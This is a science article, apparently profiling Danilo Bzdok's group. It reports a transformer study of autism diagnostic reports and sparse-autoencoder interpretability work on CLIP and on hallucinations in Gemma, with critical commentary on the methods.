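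The letter was a reply to Hannah Hobson and Petty, who saw the growing variety of diagnosed people as a sign of progress. They cited the recognition of a female form of autism that, in their view, the older, mostly male picture had missed. Mottron and Bzdok answered that without a biological marker nobody can establish whether the female form is the same condition.

The official criteria are in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The review *Autism Spectrum Disorder and Epilepsy* reproduces them from the manual's latest revision. A person must have all three kinds of social difficulty: with back-and-forth interaction, nonverbal communication and relationships. The person must also show at least two kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour, such as repetitive movements, insistence on sameness, intense interests or unusual reactions to sensations.

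### How the model found the telling sentences

Jack Stanley, a doctoral student in Bzdok's group, led the study, which appeared in the journal *Cell* in March 2025. The other co-authors were Emmett Rabot, Reddy, Mottron and Eugene Belilovsky, a machine-learning researcher at Concordia University and Mila. The team used 4,272 reports on 1,080 children from one specialised clinic in Montreal. According to Psychiatric News (2025), the children were seven years old on average, 79% were male, and 429 received an autism diagnosis.

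Professionals with 5 to 20 years of experience had written the reports in French and had not been told to follow the DSM-5. They described the child's behaviour and history but did not suggest a diagnosis. A group of physicians made the diagnosis later.

According to Scimex's *Social skills may not be the most useful indicator*, the group started with a transformer pre-trained on about 489 million sentences. It then fine-tuned the model by training it further on the clinical reports until the model could predict whether a child would receive the diagnosis.

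To find out which passages drove a prediction, the group added what Mila's *Using LLMs to better understand autism diagnosis* describes as a separate interpretability module based on attention. It works on whole sentences, which are easier for a reader to judge than single words. In its standard form, such a module takes a vector sᵢ (a list of numbers) for each sentence and computes a weight aᵢ from it. The weights are positive and add up to one. The classifier then sees only the weighted sum:

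r = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

A sentence with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to r. Training therefore gives more weight to sentences that help predict the diagnosis, and researchers can identify those sentences by their weights.

The group then compared the vectors of the highest-weighted sentences with those of the DSM-5 criteria. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

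cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a note about a child spinning in circles can match the criterion for repetitive movements even if the two share no words.

### What mattered for the diagnosis

The sentences that best predicted autism resembled the criteria for repetitive behaviour, special interests and unusual perception. Psychiatric News reported that they did not overlap with the social criteria. "Flapping", a repetitive hand movement, appeared 21.5 times as often in the reports of children with a diagnosis as in those of children without one. Bzdok told IVADO that the social criteria still matter, but less than the others, and that the field has assumed the opposite for forty years.

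This conclusion is stronger than the data support, because every child in the study had already come to an autism clinic. McGill University's *AI analysis of healthcare records reveals key factors in autism diagnosis* explains that social difficulties were not much more common in the diagnosed children than in those for whom clinicians ruled out autism. Suppose that 95% of the diagnosed children and 90% of the others have trouble making friends, compared with 10% of children in general. This difficulty would barely help clinicians identify the autistic children within the clinic, but it would be very useful for deciding whom to send there. A feature that the manual requires for the diagnosis can also be essential even if it doesn't distinguish autistic children from children with other conditions.

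The result supports a narrower claim, that repetitive and sensory behaviour separates autism from the conditions clinicians confuse with it. Mottron gave IVADO the example of a child with severe ADHD whose impulsive behaviour drives other children away. On standard assessments, that child's isolation can look like autism.

### Criticism of the study

Clinicians debated the paper on the Student Doctor Network, a professional forum, after clausewitz2 recommended it in *LLMs and autism diagnosis*. The contributors are pseudonymous, so their objections can be judged only on their merits. One of them gives the model's accuracy as 79.4% and expects to do better in person. For comparison, always answering "not autistic" would be right for 60% of the children in this sample.

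The same contributor also pointed out that there are only a few ways to write that a child flaps his hands, but many ways to describe a failure to share attention with another person. A model can learn a fixed phrase from far fewer examples, so repetitive behaviour might rank higher partly because it is easier to put into words. Pre-training reduces this problem because the model already represents different phrasings of the same idea similarly, but with data from about a thousand children, the problem probably remains to some extent.

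Another contributor pointed out that accuracy was lower for some groups, including children over twelve, and asked whether "flapping" would mean the same in a child who also had a tic disorder. Stanley and colleagues acknowledged the lack of geographical diversity. *We may be getting a key sign of autism all wrong* (BBC Science Focus, 2025) noted that they also did not compare the important criteria for boys and girls. The study therefore cannot settle the dispute with Hobson and Petty about a female form of autism.

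The model may also have learned the habits of one clinic. Running it on reports from another centre without retraining, as clausewitz2 suggested, would be a good test. Mottron's team showed hundreds of videos of hand-flapping to experts around the world, who largely agreed on which movements looked autistic. That suggests the sign is not peculiar to Montreal, though it does not show how much weight doctors elsewhere give it.

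Mottron told IVADO that informal descriptions had become a better predictor than genetics and brain imaging combined. The comparison gives the reports an advantage over genes and scans, because clinicians wrote the reports to inform the decision that the model was predicting.

### Interpreting clinicians through a model

The group wanted to know what experienced clinicians respond to, which clinicians often cannot fully explain themselves. Stanley told BBC Science Focus that the aim was never to build an "autism detector". The group trained a model to reproduce the clinicians' decisions, then examined the model, which is easier to inspect than a person. The abstract for Bzdok's University of Oxford seminar, *Large language models deconstruct the clinical intuition behind diagnosing autism* (2025), calls the sentence module an "explainability strategy".

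For this to work, the model has to reach its answers for the same reasons as the clinicians, and it has to rely on the highlighted sentences. Accuracy of 79.4% is only partial evidence that the reasons match, since a model can agree with a doctor for different reasons. The doctors also saw the children, and may have responded to a tone of voice that nobody wrote down. A forum contributor noted that randomly chosen sentences also predicted the diagnosis better than chance, though much less well than the highlighted ones. This suggests that the module finds informative sentences, but that useful information is also spread through the rest of the report.

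When IVADO asked Bzdok what clinicians might now change because of the findings, he replied that they must keep following the official criteria. He hopes that data will eventually guide revisions to those criteria, which expert committees now decide.

The sentence module identifies which parts of a report the model relies on, but not how the network's internal parts turn them into a prediction. Stanley later co-wrote the group's 2025 study of hallucinations in transformers, which examines the internal workings of those networks.

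## Interpretability research on vision and language transformers

In 2025 Bzdok co-wrote three papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts. Two are about models that process images, and one is about both images and text.

Sonia Joseph, a researcher at Mila, McGill and Meta, led the two image papers, which she wrote with Suresh and other colleagues and which appeared in April 2025. *Prisma* introduced free software for studying vision models. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* tested how precisely one such model could be controlled from the inside. Bzdok is seventh of ten authors on the first and seventh of nine on the second. Blake Richards, also of Mila and McGill, is last on both. The last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised the work, while a place in the middle is little guide to what someone contributed.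 Joseph and Richards had published together on mechanistic interpretability in 2023.

*From Noise to Narrative* (September 2025) examines why transformers hallucinate, or produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Bzdok is the last of its five authors, who also include Joseph. Praneet Suresh, a doctoral student in Bzdok's group, and Jack Stanley, who had led the autism study, contributed equally to the paper. According to the Bzdok Lab, Suresh works on mechanistic interpretability and on psychedelic data.

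### How a sparse autoencoder works

A transformer keeps a vector for each word or image patch and updates it at every layer. In the smaller models the group studied, this vector has 768 numbers, and most of them respond to several unrelated concepts rather than to a single one, such as dogs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction. A direction is a particular pattern across all 768 numbers. These patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

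A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. Unlike the autoencoder in Bzdok's 2015 paper, it has a hidden layer much wider than its input. Researchers run the transformer on many inputs and record the vector x at one layer. An encoder converts x into a long list of feature activations, f₁(x) to fₘ(x), none of them negative. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

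x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + b

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, b is a constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

The squared error is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The other term, called an L1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for every unit of activation. If λ is 0.1, a feature with an activation of 2 adds 0.2, so keeping it lowers the loss only if the squared error would rise by more than 0.2 without it. Most activations therefore fall to zero. The number of features that remain active for a given input is called L0. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

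The loss has no term for meaning, so researchers name a feature after training by looking at the inputs that activate it most. To test whether the feature affects the model's behaviour, they can steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the vector, x + αdᵢ, and running the remaining layers.

### The Prisma toolkit

There was good software for this kind of work on language models, but hardly any for vision models. Prisma lets researchers read and change the internal activations of more than 75 image and video transformers in a common way. It keeps the naming conventions of TransformerLens, a popular library for language models, so researchers can move between the two. Joseph and colleagues also released more than 80 trained SAEs and related models. Their SAEs have 49,152 features, 64 for each of the 768 numbers in the activation vector.

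Most of them were for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a tabby cat", but it is easy to mislead. If someone writes "tiger" on the picture, CLIP may label it "tiger". In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues found 495 features that were more active when an image had such writing, and set them to zero. Accuracy on three collections of these images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 percentage points. An existing defence did about as well, with 73%, 66% and 83%.

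Of the 12,000 features the group tested in the last layer, only 1,322 passed its threshold for steerability, and about 100 could push all of CLIP's probability onto a single concept.

### Comparing images with text

In Prisma's most puzzling result, Joseph and colleagues found more than 500 active features per image patch (a measure called L0), compared with 12 to 74 per token (a word or part of one) in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They suggested that part of the gap comes from how the two models divide their input. CLIP processes an image as about 50 patches, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens. Spreading the image's features over 1,024 pieces would give 500 × 50 / 1,024, or about 25 per piece, which is within the range for text.

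The adjusted figure compares total activations per input, whereas L0 counts the active features in a single vector. Anyone trying to read the vector for one patch still has to interpret 500 features, however many other patches there are. The totals, about 25,000 activations for an image and 12,000 to 76,000 for a full GPT-2 input, are similar only because the comparison uses the longest text GPT-2 accepts, 1,024 tokens. A paragraph of 100 tokens would produce 1,200 to 7,400. The steering paper doesn't make this adjustment, and reports 300 to 700 features per patch against an average of 20 to 50 per token.

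Joseph and colleagues offered the patch count as one of four possible explanations. The others were that images are denser in information, that patches differ from the extra token CLIP uses to summarise the whole image, and that training methods borrowed from language suit images poorly. Their evaluation tables point towards the last of these, specifically a weak sparsity penalty. In eleven of the twelve layers, the SAEs for image patches had between 757 and 1,008 active features and reproduced 99% of the variation in the vectors. Each vector has 768 numbers and can be rebuilt exactly from at most 768 directions, so most of these SAEs used more features than a full reconstruction needs.

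In the remaining layer, the penalty was hundreds of times stronger. L0 fell to 89 active features and the share of variation reproduced fell to 72%, yet CLIP worked almost as well with the reconstruction as with the original vector. The language SAEs that the group trained for its hallucination study had 11 to 68 active features and reproduced 70% to 92% of the variation. Images and text may therefore need similar numbers of features for similar accuracy, although one layer is weak evidence.

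Other researchers have worked with far sparser vision SAEs. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used 128 active features to steer the last layer of a larger CLIP model and improved its accuracy on three datasets. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* found that sparsity and a wide dictionary contributed most to producing features with a single meaning. This suggests that SAEs with a thousand active features are less likely to produce such features, though Prisma's own SAEs limited to 64 or 128 active features per patch still had features with several meanings.

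### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Joseph and colleagues found that in some layers, replacing the original vector with its SAE reconstruction improved the model, even though a reconstruction leaves something out. With a 64-feature SAE on CLIP's summary token in the last layer, the model's loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578. In a middle layer of DINO, a vision model that learns without captions, the loss fell from 1.885 to 1.869. The group suggested that the SAE might remove noise, but left the cause open.

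The CLIP margin is tiny. Guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 image categories gives a loss of 6.908. The advantage over guessing was already small on this scale, and the reconstruction increased it by about 3%. The loss can also fall because a model becomes slightly more confident in answers it already had right. Classification accuracy would better show whether the reconstruction is an improvement.

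### Features from pure noise

For the hallucination study, Suresh and colleagues generated 1.3 million images in which every pixel value was random, ran them through CLIP, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the resulting vectors at each of CLIP's 12 layers. They then ran 50,000 real photographs through CLIP to find out what the SAEs' features responded to.

They called a feature pure if the labels of the 16 photographs that activated it most were close in meaning, with an average cosine similarity above 0.75. Many features met this threshold. Those in early layers mostly responded to textures and repeated patterns, while the sixth layer had features for furry dogs and cheeseburgers, and the last layer had features for elephants, cat faces and jack-o'-lanterns.

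In the harder test, steering, the group took 32 photographs that did not activate a feature, added the feature's direction to CLIP's internal vectors, and checked whether the model now gave the feature's label. They counted a feature as steerable only if all 32 answers changed to that label. A smaller but "non-negligible" number of features passed, mainly in the early and middle layers.

The group also trained SAEs on the same noise from different random starting points and compared the resulting features. The overlap was 35% in the first three layers, 14% in layers five and six, and 25% in the deeper ones. These figures are Jaccard indices, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. If each set has 100 features, an index of 14% means they share about 25.

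Suresh and colleagues read this as a sign of "conceptual wandering", in which CLIP settles on simple features, explores many possible meanings in its middle layers, and then narrows them down. But CLIP was frozen throughout and gives the same vectors for the same image every time; only the SAE training differed. Low overlap in the middle layers shows that many different dictionaries fit those vectors about equally well, which could be true even if CLIP isn't exploring.

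### Scrambled pictures and sentences

For the next experiment, the group used SAEs trained on ordinary images and text. It cut photographs into squares and text into groups of consecutive words, then shuffled the pieces. The language model was Pythia-160m, a small open model. The table gives the average number of active features per token in four of its twelve layers.

| Layer | Intact text | 30-word pieces | 10-word pieces | 6-word pieces | 2-word pieces | Single words |
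|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 80.2 | 91.5 | 130.4 | 149.0 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 14.9 |

In layer 9, the number of active features more than doubled. It rose steadily as the pieces of text got smaller, even though the text had less meaning.

The image result is much weaker. The largest increase, in layer 6, was 4%, from 966 to 1,004 features, and most other layers changed by less than 1%. Some of the extra features may simply have responded to the artificial edges created by shuffling, which increased as the pieces got smaller. CLIP divides a picture into squares 32 pixels wide, but the shuffled squares were 28, 56 or 112 pixels wide, so the cuts ran through CLIP's patches.

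In both cases, the SAEs were also trained on ordinary inputs. An SAE may need many poorly fitting features to approximate an unfamiliar vector, even if the transformer is not representing more concepts. Training another SAE on scrambled text and comparing the two would help distinguish poor fit from a real increase in concepts.

### Predicting and reducing hallucinations

The group then studied actual hallucinations by having Gemma 2B-IT, a Google model with about two billion parameters, summarise 1,006 articles. Another model, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary on its faithfulness to the article, not its truth, from 0 (entirely faithful) to 1 (heavily hallucinated).

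Suresh and colleagues tried to predict a summary's score from the features that the article activated before Gemma began generating the summary. They took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the article, then fitted partial least squares, a linear method that reduces thousands of features to a few combinations that track the score. They tested it on articles they had not used for fitting. Features from layer 11 gave the best result, explaining 27% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.271). The method correctly predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median 73.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Features from layer 18, the last layer they tried, did not predict the score.

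The method's advantage was uneven across four other tests. The scores are AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a hallucinated answer above a correct one; guessing gives 50%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the group's method scored 70.8% at its best layer, compared with 68.9% for an older method that checks how similar the model's alternative answers are to one another. On CoQA, which has questions about a passage, the older method scored higher, 66.4% to 53.9%. However, the older method can be used only after the model has produced answers, while the group's method needs only the prompt.

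To test whether the features contributed to the hallucinations, the group set the ten most predictive of the 16,384 features in layer 11 to zero. For the 252 summaries in the worst-scoring quarter, their average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. In one summary, Gemma had originally written that a review of care for older people in Wales would finish by the end of 2023, a claim that was not in the article. After the change, it wrote only that the passage was about the review.

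That example shows that making a summary vaguer can improve its score, since it then has less in it to get wrong. The summaries chosen for the test also had scores averaging 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, which left little room to rise, so almost any change in wording would probably have lowered them. Switching off ten random features would have shown how much of the fall was due to this, but the paper does not include that comparison.

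Mila's *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, which announced the study's acceptance at NeurIPS 2025, presents the method under the heading "Ready for deployment", but the evidence falls well short of that. An average of 0.72 is still a bad score, and Suresh and colleagues wrote that it remains to be seen how their findings apply to models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

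### Trained and random networks

There are serious doubts about whether readable SAE features show what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature and then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, these predictions were about as good for the random networks, which had learned nothing, as for the trained ones. However, features in the random networks mostly responded to one particular token, while those in the trained networks became more abstract in later layers.

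A similar objection applies to the purity test. CLIP arranges photographs by meaning, so even a random direction in its later layers might have similar photographs at one end. If random directions passed the test as often as the features derived from noise, the test would show how CLIP organises photographs but not how it processes noise.

Steering partly addresses this. A random network has no learned link between a direction and the label "elephant", so a feature that turns 32 unrelated pictures into elephants must connect with something CLIP learned. However, this evidence covers only the features that passed the steering test, and it does not establish that CLIP uses the direction when it processes noise, or even a picture of an elephant. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in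 which an edit changed a model's answer through a previously inactive route. The survey also recommends adding the SAE's reconstruction error back after an edit, so that the effect comes from the chosen features alone. Suresh and colleagues did this when they suppressed the ten features in Gemma.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that even successful edits can be weak evidence that an SAE has identified the directions a network uses. They trained SAEs on language models while holding key parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits and 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.72 and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.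 A good reconstruction, such as the 99% in Prisma, therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has identified the directions the network uses.

Random directions don't always perform this well. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models a blank white image, added one SAE feature to the part that processes images, and asked the models what they saw. Random vectors of the same size produced much worse descriptions than real features. The same control would strengthen the noise experiment.

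### Work since the hallucination study

Researchers elsewhere have cited the CLIP work. *Sparse CLIP* (2026), on training vision models to be interpretable from the start, cites both April papers, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) cites the one on steering.

Bzdok's group has continued with language models. Praneet Suresh's profile page on Mila's website has the abstracts of two newer papers. One of them, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), extends the scrambling experiment to inputs that a deployed model might receive. Small typing errors and jailbreak prompts, meant to get around a model's safety training, also increased the number of active features. The group used this number to measure how unusual a prompt is and to guide further training that makes models more robust. If the extra features come from the SAE rather than the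 language model, the count may still work as a warning, but it would not explain why the model fails.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) deals with another weakness of this research, that most studies examine a single copy of a network. The group compared the attention heads, the components that move information between words, in language models trained from different random starting points. Heads in the middle layers differed most from one copy to the next, and in deeper layers the unstable heads mattered more to the model's output than their neighbours did. The vectors that pass between layers, on which the group had trained its SAEs, were comparatively stable. Weight decay, a common training method that keeps parameters small, made the heads much more consistent.
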